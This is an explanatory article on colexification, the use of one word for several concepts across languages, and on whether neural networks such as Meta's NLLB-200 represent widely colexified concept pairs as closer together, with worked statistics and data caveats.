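# Do neural networks confuse the concepts that human languages put under one word?

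## What is colexification, and what would count as a neural network sharing it?

Colexification is the use of one word form in a language for two or more distinct concepts, whatever the reason. Spanish *dedo* and Catalan *dit* each mean both finger and toe. Vietnamese *xanh* covers blue and green. German *böse*, said of a person, can mean angry or evil. *Semantic maps and the typology of colexification* (François, 2008) introduced the term and defines a language as colexifying two senses if, and only if, it can use the same lexical form for both.

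Some of these pairings recur in languages with no known common ancestor. Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, machine translation and image recognition, also have to sort the world into concepts. They learn to do this by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until they perform well on examples. The question is whether they confuse the same concepts that languages put under one word.

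The question matters for AI safety because some ways of monitoring a model depend on finding where it represents a concept such as deceit or harm. These methods fail if the model does not separate that concept from related ones, such as a lie from an honest mistake. If networks tend to blur the pairs of concepts that languages put under one word, researchers could use records of the world's vocabularies to choose which pairs to check.

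### Related meanings and accidents

Linguists divide words with several meanings into two main kinds. In polysemy, the meanings are related, as with *dish*, which can mean a plate or the meal on it. In homonymy, which many linguists call homophony, unrelated meanings share a form by accident, as with the *bank* that lends money and the *bank* of a river. Colexification covers both kinds, and *The Origins of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications* (Tjuka, 2023) uses both words as examples of it.

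Polysemy arises when speakers extend a word to a new meaning, and homonymy when sound changes make two separate words identical. Tjuka, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications with New Workflows and Data*, class German *böse* as polysemy and English *ear* (on a head, on a stalk of grain) as homophony. They class Vietnamese *xanh* as underspecification, because it has one broad meaning that other languages split. For most languages, nobody knows enough of the history to sort words this way, which is a large part of why the neutral term "colexification" caught on.

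François counts two meanings as separate concepts if some language has a word that covers one but not the other. English *straight* can mean both "honest" and "frank", and an English speaker might well feel these as a single meaning, but French *droit* can mean "honest" and not "frank", so for purposes of comparison they count as two. By the same test, *xanh* joins two concepts even if its speakers have one broad one. The list of concepts therefore depends on which languages someone has compared.

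Two languages can share a pairing only because they inherited or borrowed it, in which case the match is not evidence about meaning. François gives the example of "hear" and "feel". Latin had separate verbs for them, and Catalan and Italian each merged the two later. The languages of Vanuatu, however, inherited the same merger from a common ancestor. Bislama, the creole spoken there, also has it, in a verb that came from English *hear him* but took its range of meanings from the local languages. A pairing found in many languages may therefore have arisen only once.

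This is why researchers count language families as well as languages. If the ancestor of thirty languages happened to have one word for two unrelated things, all thirty might have inherited it, so they would count as only one coincidence. As an illustration, suppose that any one family has a one-in-a-thousand chance of using the same word for a particular pair of things by coincidence, and that there are 193 independent families, the number in the sample described in UPF's *Why do both birds and planes have wings?* (2026). The chance that at least one family does so is about 18%, and the chance that three or more do is about 0.1%. Requiring at least three families would therefore remove most coincidences, though about five in five thousand candidate pairs would still pass by chance. The researchers who used that sample set a similar threshold. *Reuse what you can, differentiate what you must*,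 a 2026 account of the work, reports that their findings held when they made it looser or tighter.

Finger and toe would pass any reasonable threshold. Brochhagen and Boleda (2022), in *When do languages use the same word for different meanings?*, report that at least 135 languages use one word for both. The pair's entry in CLICS, the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications, spans 29 families. Some of these cases may be borrowed, since the Imbabura Quechua form, *didu*, looks very much like a loan from Spanish *dedo*. Spanish itself is missing from the entry, so a gap in the database does not show that a language keeps two meanings apart. But borrowing can hardly explain why Secoya, in the Amazon, and Takia, in Papua New Guinea, both use one word for finger and toe. Brochhagen (2024), in *Language evolution in silico*, concludes that neither ancestry nor geography explains patterns like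 this one.

A colexification that recurs in unrelated language families is good evidence that many groups of people separately found the same link in meaning. It is weaker evidence of how strong that link is. François raised the idea of using the counts to measure how close two meanings are, but called it debatable. A pair found in only one family may be a coincidence, or its speakers may have drawn a real connection that nobody else did, and the count alone cannot show which.

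### How a network represents a concept

A neural network works only with numbers, so a language model first splits text into words or parts of words and converts each piece into a list of numbers, called a vector. A series of layers then recomputes each vector using the surrounding text. The vector that a network computes internally for a word, sentence or image is its representation of that item.

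Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, extracted vectors of this kind from a Meta translation model that has 12 layers on its input side and represents each piece of text with 1,024 numbers. Mathewson put words from 135 languages into the English sentence "I saw a … near the river", or fed them in alone, and averaged the vectors of each word's pieces.

A neural network given a word produces a vector for that word, not for a concept. If the input is *dedo* by itself, "finger" and "toe" get the same vector because they share the word, so the match isn't evidence that the network confuses the two concepts. To test for that, researchers have to compare the two meanings in a language with separate words for them, such as English, average over many languages or sentences, or use pictures instead of words.

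The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly they point the same way, from −1 (opposite) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (the same direction). The formula is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v means "multiply the matching numbers and add up the results", and |u| is the length of u. Suppose a toy network uses only two numbers, and puts finger at (4, 3), toe at (3, 4) and kettle at (−3, 4). All three vectors have length 5. For finger and toe the top line is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. For finger and kettle it is 4×(−3) + 3×4 = 0, so the cosine is 0. Length drops out: doubling finger to (8, 6) changes nothing.

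A high cosine means little by itself. Adding 10 to every number in the toy network moves finger to (14, 13) and kettle to (7, 14). This raises their cosine from 0 to about 0.94, even though the three points keep the same positions relative to each other. Real networks have this problem because their vectors tend to lie in a narrow cone. Researchers deal with it by subtracting the average vector, or by checking only whether one set of pairs has higher cosines than another.

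A feature is a direction in a network's representation space that corresponds to one property or concept. In the original toy network, suppose that the direction (1, 1) corresponds to being a digit and (1, −1) to belonging to a hand rather than a foot. Projecting a vector onto each direction gives the amount of each property. Finger and toe both score about 4.9 on "digit", but finger scores +0.7 on "hand" and toe scores −0.7. Their representations are therefore mostly the same, with a small difference along the "hand" direction.

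Two dimensions have room for only two independent features, so a third feature, such as one for kettles, has no independent direction left. Larger networks face a similar limit. Superposition is the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions, which causes some interference between them. Researchers try to undo it with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each representation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set.

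### What "confusion" could mean

Spanish uses *dedo* for both fingers and toes, but as Brochhagen and Boleda note, speakers can say *dedo del pie* ("finger of the foot") when the difference matters. Using one word for two concepts is therefore not itself a confusion, and "conceptual confusion" needs a definition before anyone can look for it in a network. It could mean that the two concepts have close representations, that they share features, or that the network wrongly substitutes one for the other.

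A higher cosine between *finger* and *toe* than between comparable pairs would be evidence of closeness. Brochhagen and Boleda give similarity scores from fastText, a program that learns word vectors from text. On a scale with a maximum of 1, *toe* and *finger* score 0.47, while *toe* and *bird* score 0.06. That difference shows only that two body parts are closer than a body part and an animal. A useful comparison would be with a pair such as *toe* and *knee*, which are also both body parts but are less likely to share a word.

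Mathewson directly tested the closeness of 5,050 pairs of basic concepts. Pairs that share a word in at least three language families had an average cosine of 0.37, against 0.29 for pairs that never share one. Pairs that share a word in just one family averaged 0.30, barely higher than pairs that never do, as one would expect if many of them share a word by accident.

A researcher testing for shared features would look for a direction that responds to fingers and toes but to little else. A feature for "noun" or "part of the body" would be weak evidence because it is too general. The evidence would be stronger if turning the finger-and-toe feature up or down changed how the model handled both words.

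It would be an error for a model to write "finger" when the picture or passage makes clear that a toe is meant. The model has to be working in a language with separate words for the two, because *dedo* is a correct Spanish label for either. In translation from Spanish, rendering *me duele el dedo* as "my finger hurts" is a reasonable guess without context, but a mistake if the speaker has just taken off a shoe. The error rate also needs a baseline, because English text mentions fingers more often than toes and a model that is unsure may default to the more common word.

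Any of these can hold without the others. In the toy network, finger and toe have a closeness of 0.96, but a later layer can still tell them apart perfectly by the sign of the "hand" feature. Two vectors can also be close because of many small, general overlaps, with no feature specific to digits. Conversely, Brochhagen observes that a finger may look like a sausage although the two seldom share a context or come to mind together. A network could use one shape feature for both and still keep their vectors far apart. Substitution also doesn't require blurred concepts, since a small child who calls a cow a "doggy" may just not know the word *cow*.

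### Three explanations that fit the same result

If a network represents finger and toe as more similar than matched pairs, one possible explanation is that it copied the similarity from a language that uses one word for both, such as Spanish. A translation model's training data pairs *dedo* with *finger* in some sentences and with *toe* in others, so training pulls both English words towards the Spanish one, and therefore towards each other. If copying is the only cause, the effect should be weaker in a network trained only on text in languages with separate words for the two, and absent in one trained only on pictures.

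To test for the simplest form of copying, in which identical words yield identical vectors, Mathewson excluded every language that uses the same word for both concepts. The gap hardly changed. But the model had learned to translate among 200 languages, so the excluded languages could still have influenced its vectors for the others.

Another explanation is that the network and the speakers both responded to similarities in the world. Fingers and toes have joints and nails, come in fives, and sit at the ends of limbs. Anything that learns to describe bodies concisely might group them, even if it never encountered a language with one word for both. (The natural abstraction hypothesis is a much broader claim, that the world's structure leads many different learners to the same high-level concepts.) If this explanation is right, the effect should also appear in networks that had no exposure to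 colexifying languages.

Colexification and closeness in a network may correlate only because both reflect general relatedness. Networks place related concepts near each other, and related concepts are more likely to share a word. The best pairs for testing this explanation are those where relatedness is a poor guide to word-sharing. Left and right score 0.57 in the fastText figures, above toe and finger, but speakers who used one word for both could not give clear directions. In experiments with artificial languages, Karjus, Blythe and colleagues (2021, *Conceptual similarity and communicative need shape colexification*) found that people avoided giving one word to similar meanings that they often had to tell apart. If networks track only relatedness, left and right should be at least as close in them as finger and toe, and colexification should not predict closeness among pairs matched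 for relatedness.

These explanations can be true at the same time, and ordinary text makes them hard to distinguish. English has separate words for *finger* and *toe*, but English writers describe breaking and counting both, and painting the nails of both, so a network trained only on English text could learn the likeness from those descriptions. If such a network represented the two as similar, that would be evidence against copying from Spanish, but it would not show that the network could have found the likeness without people's descriptions. A network trained on images without captions is a cleaner test.

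## Which concepts do human languages put under one word, and why?

To compare neural networks with languages, researchers need a list of the concept pairs that languages put under one word. Many take this list from the CLICS database, as Mathewson did to compare languages with a translation model, so the database's gaps carry over into their results.

### How CLICS finds colexifications

Linguists often record a language's basic vocabulary by working through a list of concepts, usually labelled in English or another widely spoken language, and writing down the local word for each. CLICS combines these word lists from many earlier projects. Because the projects label concepts differently, its editors link every label to an entry in Concepticon, a catalogue of standard concepts. A program then groups each language's concepts by word form and records a colexification whenever two concepts share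 a form.

Tjuka and colleagues illustrate this with forest, tree and wood. French *bois* can mean forest or wood. Russian *derevo* can mean tree or wood, and so can a word in Yukaghir, a language of Siberia. Yaqui, spoken in Mexico, has one word for forest and tree. From these four word lists, the program would count tree–wood in two languages, forest–wood in one, and forest–tree in one.

CLICS grew from 221 language varieties (languages and dialects) in its first edition to 3,156 in its third, CLICS³. The fourth, CLICS⁴, came out in 2025 with 3,432 varieties, but its main purpose was to fix errors in how CLICS³ handled concepts and languages.

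One error in CLICS³ was that it treated broad concepts, such as Concepticon's entry "blue or green", as single concepts. If a linguist had entered Vietnamese *xanh* there, CLICS³ recorded no colexification. It could also miss Russian *noga*, which covers both foot and leg, in the same way. Linguists often don't ask for two such concepts separately if they already know that the languages they study always use one word for both, so CLICS³ missed some colexifications because they were so regular.

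CLICS⁴ splits 85 of these broad entries into their parts, so that *xanh* now appears under both blue and green. The fix can also create colexifications that nobody observed. "Sister", for example, becomes four concepts, depending on whether she is older or younger and whether her sibling is a man or a woman. A language with a single word for "sister" counts as colexifying all four, even if nobody asked about them separately.

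The other main error was including language varieties with too few words. CLICS³ was supposed to include only varieties with words for at least 250 concepts, but it checked the length of the questionnaires instead of the number of answers. Only 1,674 of the 3,156 varieties met the standard. CLICS⁴ checks each variety separately and requires words for at least 180 of the 1,800 most widely recorded concepts.

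These changes had a large effect on which pairs count as colexified. If a pair counts only when it is colexified in at least three language families, CLICS³ has 4,228 colexified pairs and CLICS⁴ has 3,986, but only 2,874 are in both. About a third of the pairs in CLICS³ are missing from CLICS⁴, some of them because CLICS⁴ covers fewer concepts. A study that sorts pairs into "colexified" and "not colexified" could get somewhat different results depending on the edition it uses.

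### Missing words and English labels

If CLICS shows no colexification of two concepts in a language, the language may have separate words for them, or its word list may be missing a word for one of them. In *Computing Detailed Colexifications with Missing Data Information from the CLICS⁴ Collection*, Snee and List (2026) distinguish three reasons for a missing word. The language may have no word for the concept, as with "mosquito" in parts of the Himalayas where there are no mosquitoes. The questionnaire may not have included the concept. Or the questionnaire may have included it, but nobody recorded an answer for that language.

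Snee and List wrote a program that separates true absences from missing data, and tried it on 20 concepts in 20 languages. For Rahung, a language of northeastern India, the questionnaire lacked seven of the concepts, including pain, hunger and blame, and an eighth had no recorded word. The remaining 12 concepts form 66 of the 190 possible pairs. For the other 124 pairs, CLICS⁴ has no evidence on whether Rahung uses one word for both concepts.

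Colexification frequency is a count, not a rate, so concepts that appear on nearly every questionnaire have more chances to turn up under one word. Snee and List describe the data as "quite skewed", with reliable overlap across languages for only a few concepts, and say that nobody has investigated how this affects particular colexifications. The problem is probably worse for abstract concepts, because most of the concepts in CLICS³ are concrete objects, as Brochhagen and Boleda note.

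The concept labels are another source of bias. One of the largest collections in CLICS, the Intercontinental Dictionary Series, defines its concepts in English, and its compilers adapted their list from a dictionary of Indo-European synonyms. A distinction that matters in Quechua but not in European languages could easily be missing. Researchers often narrow the list further because they need English words to measure how related two concepts are. In the study that did most to explain colexification frequency, they dropped 230 of the 1,310 concepts for this reason.

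### Concepts that people connect easily

*Conceptual relations predict colexification across languages* (Xu, Duong and colleagues, 2020) proposes that two concepts are more likely to share a word if people find them easy to connect. A speaker who needs a name for something new can extend the word for something related, which makes the new meaning easier for listeners and children to guess.

They used 246 languages from 41 families in the Intercontinental Dictionary Series. Of all the possible pairs of concepts, 8,909 shared a word in at least two languages, and 574,785 did so in one language or none. Only about 1.5% of pairs therefore recur even once. Xu and colleagues tested how well five measures could tell the two groups apart:

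- **Association.** How often people who are given one word respond with the other. Most of the data came from Human Brain Cloud, an online game with about four million recorded responses.
- **Similarity.** The cosine between the two words' vectors in word2vec, an early neural model that learns a vector for each word from the words that appear around it in text.
- **Usage.** How often the two words appeared in English books in 1949.
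- **Difference in concreteness.** How far apart people rate the two words on a scale from abstract to concrete.
- **Difference in emotional tone.** How far apart people rate them on a scale from negative to positive.

The ratings of concreteness and tone were a rough way to detect metaphor. *Slime*, for example, once meant only a physical substance but later also came to mean moral evil.

For each test, Xu and colleagues took all 8,909 colexified pairs and an equal number of non-colexified pairs, so guessing would be right half the time. Association classified about 70% of pairs correctly. Usage did no better than chance, and the two metaphor measures did only somewhat better.

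Almost all of association's mistakes were colexified pairs that it missed. Xu and colleagues report 0.6% false positives and 32.7% false negatives, which fit an accuracy of about 70% only if they are shares of all the pairs in the test. Half of those pairs were colexified, so association must have missed about two-thirds of the colexified ones. This is probably because most pairs of words never come up together in an association game, so they score zero even if they are distantly related.

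Word2vec gives every pair a score, and by itself it was about as accurate as all five measures combined. This is a direct, positive test of closeness in a neural model. But the comparison pairs were sampled at random from those that languages do not regularly colexify, so most would have been as unrelated as fire and grandfather. General relatedness alone would be enough to distinguish them from pairs like fire and flame.

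Xu and colleagues also asked why some pairs share a word in many more languages than others. Association was the best predictor, clearly ahead of word2vec, and adding the other measures did not help, but the relationship was weak. The paper plots the rank correlations without printing their values, on a scale that stops at 0.25. Even a correlation of 0.25 would account for only about 6% of the variation in the rankings. Association is therefore somewhat useful for predicting whether any language uses one word for two concepts, but it tells us very little about how many languages do.

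Some of this weakness may come from using English words to stand for concepts. If most people respond to *sheet* with *pillow*, the data will miss any link between sheets of paper and envelopes, which share a word in some languages, so Xu and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound. The uneven mix of languages is a less likely cause. Xu and colleagues estimated colexification frequency in three ways, correcting for language family, climate or region, and the estimates correlated with each other at 0.94 or higher. The results also held when they sampled only one language from each family.

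Indirect links mattered too. Few people respond to *birch* with *sap*, but both are associated with *tree*. On average, pairs linked through one intermediate concept shared a word less often than directly associated pairs, and pairs linked through two shared a word less often still. This fits a history in which words spread to new meanings in small steps, such as from fire to flame and then perhaps to red.

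Frequently colexified concepts are usually associated, but strongly associated concepts often don't share a word. In their supplement, Xu and colleagues report that 92 of the 100 most frequently colexified pairs had at least some direct association, while only 47 of the 100 most strongly associated pairs shared a word in any of the languages. The pairs that didn't share one included *west* and *east*, and *good* and *bad*. The pairs with the highest word2vec similarity also included many numerals that don't share a word, such as *three* and *six*. If ease of connection were all that mattered, these pairs should be among the most commonly colexified, because people connect them very easily.

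### Concepts that are too easy to confuse

Reusing words keeps a vocabulary small and easy to learn, but it also causes misunderstandings if listeners cannot tell from the context which meaning a speaker has in mind. Brochhagen and Boleda therefore suggested that languages should most often put two concepts under one word when the concepts are related, but not so closely that people often have to choose between them. They called this the Goldilocks principle.

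To test it, they took 203,056 data points from CLICS³, covering 1,453 concepts and 1,259 languages. Each data point was a pair of concepts in one language. Half were colexified, and the rest were a random sample of pairs that were not. Their model estimates the probability *p* that a language colexifies a pair:

logit(*p*) = β₀ + β₁ · resource + s(relatedness) + β₂ · P + β₃ · G

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. "Resource" records whether the relatedness score comes from English or Dutch words, the only two languages with good enough data. P is higher if many other languages colexify the pair, with closer relatives counting for more, and G does the same for geographical neighbours. These two terms prevent inherited and borrowed colexifications from being counted as independent evidence.

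The important term is s(relatedness), a curve whose shape is estimated from the data. An ordinary regression would fit a straight line, which can't rise and then fall. The model penalizes bends, so the curve turns only if that substantially improves the fit.

Brochhagen and Boleda measured relatedness by fastText similarity, by association, and by a blend of the two. The blend predicted colexification best, beating fastText alone by nearly six standard errors but association alone by only about two. The full model classified 84% of the data points correctly. That figure isn't comparable to the 70% in the earlier study, because this model also had information about what other languages do with the same pair of concepts.

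As expected, the predicted probability that two concepts share a word rose at first with how closely related they were. Three and yes, which have almost nothing in common, were unlikely to share a word. Bright and yellow were more likely to, and calf and cattle more likely still. But the probability was lower for Tuesday and Thursday, even though they are more closely related than calf and cattle.

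The curve may fall for the most closely related pairs, but how far is uncertain because there are few such pairs. The best estimate falls, but the 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the model) also includes the possibility that the curve levels off. The evidence that the curve stops rising is much stronger, because the curved models did better than straight-line versions in every comparison.

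A fall would not by itself show that confusion is the cause, so Brochhagen and Boleda also looked at opposites, which differ in one respect but are otherwise as similar as two concepts can be. People also often have to choose between them. They compared opposites with pairs in which one concept is a part or a kind of the other. The average colexification rates given here come from *The interaction between cognitive ease and informativeness shapes the lexicons* (Brochhagen and Boleda, 2022), a short version of the same work, and the fastText similarities come from the longer paper.

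| Relation | Example | Number of pairs | Average similarity | Average colexification rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposites | left, right | 79 | 0.59 | 1.4% |
| Kind | calf, cattle | 155 | 0.42 | 3.1% |
| Part | toe, foot | 70 | 0.46 | 3.7% |
| None of these | three, yes | 1,001,438 | not reported | 0.06% |

Opposites had the highest similarity of the three related groups but the lowest rate of colexification. FastText similarity is high when two words appear in the same contexts, so this is what one would expect if people avoid using one word where the context would not help. *Turn left* and *turn right* fit into exactly the same conversations. (If neural networks also learn mainly from context, they might mix up left and right more often than finger and toe, even though far more languages colexify finger and toe.)

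Still, opposites shared a word more than 20 times as often as pairs with none of the three relations. At least 40 languages have one word for lend and borrow, including Guaraní in South America and Komi in Russia. The sample had only 79 pairs of opposites, so a few unusual pairs like lend and borrow could noticeably shift the average. Confusability appears to make colexification less likely, but far from impossible.

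### Sharing part of a word

A language can also name two concepts with different words that share a part, which linguists call partial colexification. Examples are English *grandfather* and *grandmother*, and Mandarin *zuǐ* ("mouth") and *zuǐchún* ("lips"). *The interaction of meaning similarity and confusability explains regularity in form-meaning mappings* (Brochhagen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether partial colexification is a compromise between the same two pressures.

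Their data came from Lexibank, the large collection of word lists that also supplies CLICS⁴. For each pair of concepts, they recorded whether a language uses the same form (full colexification), two forms with a shared part (partial colexification), or entirely different forms. UPF reports that they analysed 25,138 cases of full colexification and 193,587 of partial colexification, in 1,995 languages from 193 families.

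The study separates two things that a single relatedness score runs together. Similarity is how close two meanings are. Confusability is how often they come up in the same kinds of situations, so that a listener would have trouble telling which one a speaker meant. The combination of the two best predicted what languages do. *Reuse what you can, differentiate what you must* gives examples:

- Breast and suck have close meanings but rarely share a context, and are more likely to have the same word.
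- Ankle and wrist have close meanings and often share a context, and are more likely to have words that share only a part.
- Beard and two are neither close in meaning nor likely to share a context, and have different words.

This may help explain why the earlier curve was so uncertain at its upper end. If some closely related pairs are like breast and suck and others are like ankle and wrist, a model that scores pairs only on relatedness averages over two different patterns. The new study supports the confusion explanation, but it doesn't settle whether colexification falls or levels off as relatedness increases.

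The evidence is weaker for partial colexification than for full colexification. Identifying full colexification only requires checking whether two forms match, but identifying partial colexification requires deciding how much overlap counts as reuse and how much could be coincidence. The author considers this an open question. Partial colexification also varied more between language families, probably because it covers several ways of building words.

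Words that share a part also complicate studies of neural networks. Language models usually split words into pieces, so the inputs for *grandfather* and *grandmother* might share a piece. Their representations could then be close partly because of spelling. Removing every language that uses the same word for both concepts, as Mathewson did, would not remove this effect.

### Differences between language families

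Averages over many languages can make colexification look more universal than it is. The main evidence for variation comes from words for emotions. Jackson, Watts and colleagues compared colexifications of emotion concepts in 2,474 languages in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019). They built a network for each language family that links two emotions if they share a word, and the networks differed significantly between families.

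Behavioral Scientist's *Do Words for Emotions—Like “Happy” or “Fear”—Mean the Same Thing* reports that love, for example, is linked to concepts such as "like" and "want" in Indo-European languages, but to "pity" and "grief" in Austronesian languages, which are spoken from Madagascar to Hawaii. Language families that are geographically close tend to link concepts in similar ways, which suggests that trade, migration and conquest spread some of these links.

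All the language families separated emotions mainly by whether they are pleasant and how much they arouse the body. Joy and fear, for example, fell into different groups in every family. These two dimensions therefore seem to be widely shared, but how specific emotions are grouped depends more on history and culture.

*Universal and cultural factors shape body part vocabularies* reports that most colexifications of body parts occur in only one or two language families, even though people everywhere have much the same anatomy. Finger and toe are unusual in sharing a word in dozens of families. Some of the rare cases may be homonyms, and others may look rare only because of missing data, so this finding does not prove that people in different places see the body differently. A typical study includes only pairs that appear in at least three families, so its pairs are a selection of the most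 widespread ones.

The rarer pairs could still help trace where a network's similarities come from. If a network trained on Austronesian languages placed love and pity closer together than one trained on English did, a natural explanation would be that it copied the similarity from those languages.

### How long colexifications last

Counting language families instead of individual languages reduces the effect of inheritance, but it does not show how often colexifications arise or how long they last. To find that out, researchers need to model how languages gain and lose colexifications over time.

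Gfeller, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Lexical Change through Cross-Linguistic Colexification Patterns*, did this for 156 languages in three families: Austronesian, Indo-European and Uralic, which includes Finnish and Hungarian. They took colexifications from CLICS³ and combined them with family trees that estimate when the languages split. Their model treats each pair of concepts as a switch that is on when the pair shares a word and off when it does not. The switch has two rates:

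gain = *s* × *p*

loss = *s* × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the long-run probability that the pair shares a word, and *s* is the speed of change. If *p* is 0.8, for example, languages without the colexification gain it at four times the rate at which languages with it lose it. Doubling *s* doubles both rates but doesn't change *p*.

Stronger association went with a higher *p* in Austronesian and Indo-European, and with a lower *s* in Austronesian and Uralic. The other estimates were in the same direction, but their 95% intervals included zero. The Uralic data are thin, with 84 pairs of concepts compared with 332 for Indo-European. Gfeller and colleagues left out pairs that share a word in fewer than five languages of a family, so they could not compare common colexifications with pairs that never share a word. This may have led them to underestimate the effect of association.

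In Austronesian, at least, their estimates suggest that strong association preserves colexifications more than it creates them. The median coefficients are 2.38 for *p* (on the log-odds scale) and −1.33 for *s* (on the log scale). Suppose a weakly associated pair has a *p* of 0.1 and an *s* of 1, so its gain rate is 0.1 and its loss rate is 0.9. Raising the association score by one unit increases *p* to about 0.55 and cuts *s* to about 0.26. The gain rate then rises only to 0.14, while the loss rate drops to 0.12. If *p* started at 0.3 instead, the gain rate would fall.

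One tentative explanation is that speakers may not see very closely associated concepts as distinct. CLICS³ has separate entries for a knife and a knife for eating, and 282 of the 328 varieties with a word for the eating knife use the same word for both. English does too, and its speakers would hardly call *knife* ambiguous. By contrast, German *scharf* means both sharp and spicy, which its speakers probably regard as different, so a new word could more easily take over one of the meanings.

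Two other factors had smaller or less consistent effects. Colexifications of common concepts changed faster. For each tenfold increase in usage, the rate of change rose by about 14% in Austronesian and 19% in Indo-European, with no clear effect in Uralic. Concepts that languages often borrow words for were less likely to share a word in the long run, but this was clear only in Indo-European. A loanword may carry only one of two meanings that had shared a word, and so separate them.

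## Are colexified concepts closer together inside neural networks?

Xu and colleagues found that colexified concepts are closer together in word2vec than random pairs are. But word2vec has one fixed vector for each word, whereas modern networks recompute their vectors at each layer. The most direct test on a modern network is Mathewson's study of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model. The study used a version with 600 million parameters, which Meta trained to imitate a much larger model.

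Translation models of this type have an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the translation. Mathewson took vectors from the encoder's last layer for 13,635 words, covering 101 concepts in 135 languages. The concepts come from the Swadesh list, a standard set of basic meanings such as body parts, natural phenomena and simple actions. Languages rarely borrow words for these meanings, which reduces one source of accidental similarity.

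### Separating concepts from languages

A word's vector depends on what the word means, but also on which language it belongs to. Mathewson separated the two by writing each vector as a sum of four parts:

vector = grand mean + concept part + language shift + residual

The grand mean is the average of all the vectors. The concept part is a concept's average vector across all languages, minus the grand mean. The language shift is a language's average vector across all concepts, minus the grand mean. The residual is what remains of a vector after subtracting the other three parts.

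Here is a toy version with two concepts, two languages and one number per word:

| | Language A | Language B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fire | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Water | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The grand mean is 5. The concept part for fire is 7.5 − 5 = 2.5, and the shift for language A is 6 − 5 = 1. These three numbers add up to 8.5, but the word for fire in language A is at 9, so the residual is 0.5. In the real model, the same arithmetic applies to each of the 1,024 numbers in a vector.

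When Mathewson fed in words on their own, the concept part accounted for 44.7% of the variation among vectors, the language shift for 25.7%, and the residual for about 30%. When the words were inside the English sentence "I saw a … near the river", the language shift accounted for only 3.8%, because every word had the same surrounding text.

A large language shift can hide how close translations of the same concept are. To measure this, Mathewson divided the average distance between different concepts by the average distance between translations of the same concept. If meaning made no difference to the vectors, the ratio would be about 1. For words fed in alone it was 1.15, so translations of a concept such as *fire* were, on average, hardly closer to each other than to words for other concepts. Subtracting each language's shift raised the ratio to 2.46. For words placed in the English sentence,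 it rose only from 2.25 to 2.69, because there was little shift to remove. *Probing Conceptual Universals in a 200-Language Neural Translator*, the project's companion site, had predicted that the ratio would at least double.

### The gap between colexified pairs and the rest

The 101 concepts form 5,050 pairs. According to CLICS³, 201 of them share a word in at least three language families, 350 in two, 1,241 in one, and 3,258 in none. The first group includes bark and skin, lie and sleep, drink and eat, and big and many.

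For each pair, Mathewson averaged the cosine between the two words across languages. The mean was 0.37 for the 201 widely colexified pairs, 0.30 for pairs colexified in a single language family, and 0.29 for pairs that never share a word. The 201 include pairs colexified in at least five families, which had a mean of 0.44, so those colexified in only three or four must average less than 0.37.

The baseline is probably as high as 0.29 because a network's vectors tend to lie in a narrow cone, not because unrelated concepts are alike. The cone raises the cosines in both groups, so it does not explain why one group is higher.

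The gap survived several controls:

| Comparison | Gap in mean cosine | Cohen's *d* | Rank correlation, all pairs compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 0.08 | 1.43 | 0.13 |
| Only languages with different words for the two concepts | 0.08 | 1.41 | 0.13 |
| Same part of speech | 0.08 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| Same semantic category | 0.09 | 1.26 | 0.32 |
| Words fed in alone, language shifts removed | not reported | 1.79 | 0.22 |

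The control for different words matters most, because identical words have identical vectors. Mathewson also left out languages where the two words are nearly identical, which again changed almost nothing. This stricter filter would remove *grandfather* and *grandmother*, which differ in only 2 of 11 letters, but keep Mandarin *shùpí* ("bark", literally "tree skin") and *pífū* ("skin"), which share only one character. Shared word parts could therefore still contribute to the gap.

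The gap was larger when the words were fed in alone, which rules out the possibility that the English sentence created the effect. Most of the 101 concepts fit the sentence badly. For example, "I saw a drink near the river" does not refer to the action of drinking, and "I saw a that near the river" is ungrammatical.

### How large the effect is

Mathewson tested the gap with a statistic called U, which has a simple interpretation. Suppose each of the 201 widely colexified pairs competes against each of the 3,258 never-colexified pairs, and the pair with the higher cosine wins. U is the number of wins for the colexified pairs. It was 492,477, so their share of wins was

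492,477 / (201 × 3,258) ≈ 0.75

In other words, if you pick one pair from each group at random, the colexified pair will be the closer one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. For words fed in alone, the same calculation gives about 81%.

The difference is substantial, but the groups overlap a lot. For each colexified pair, an average of about 800 never-colexified pairs are closer together. Using CLICS³ to find concepts that are close together in this network would work much better than chance, but would miss most of the close pairs.

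Cohen's *d*, the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, makes the effect look larger. It is 1.43 here, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. If both groups followed bell curves of the same width, a *d* of 1.43 would correspond to about 84% wins, not 75%. The two figures probably disagree because colexified pairs vary more than never-colexified pairs. Some colexified pairs are very close, while others are no closer than unrelated concepts. The never-colexified pairs are so numerous that they dominate the estimate of spread, which inflates *d*.

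The effect looks much smaller when measured by rank correlation, which is how well the order of the pairs by number of language families matches their order by cosine. The correlation over all 5,050 pairs is only 0.13, even though colexified pairs have the higher cosine in 75% of comparisons.

The 75% figure excludes pairs colexified in only one or two families, while the correlation includes them. Only 201 pairs, or 4% of the total, are colexified in at least three families. Even if all of these were closer than all the other 4,849, the rank correlation between closeness and reaching three families would be only 0.34, because knowing which pairs belong to such a small group reveals little about the order of the rest. If they were closer in 75% of comparisons instead of all of them, the correlation would be about 0.17. The actual figure is probably lower because it also counts the 1,241 one-family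 pairs as more colexified than pairs with no shared word, though they are hardly any closer.

The same reasoning helps explain why the correlation rises to 0.32 within semantic categories. The gap in cosine is almost the same there and *d* is slightly lower, although Mathewson describes the effect as stronger. The mix of pairs changes much more. About half of the 783 pairs within a category share a word in at least one family, compared with about a third of all pairs, so there is more variation for the number of families to explain.

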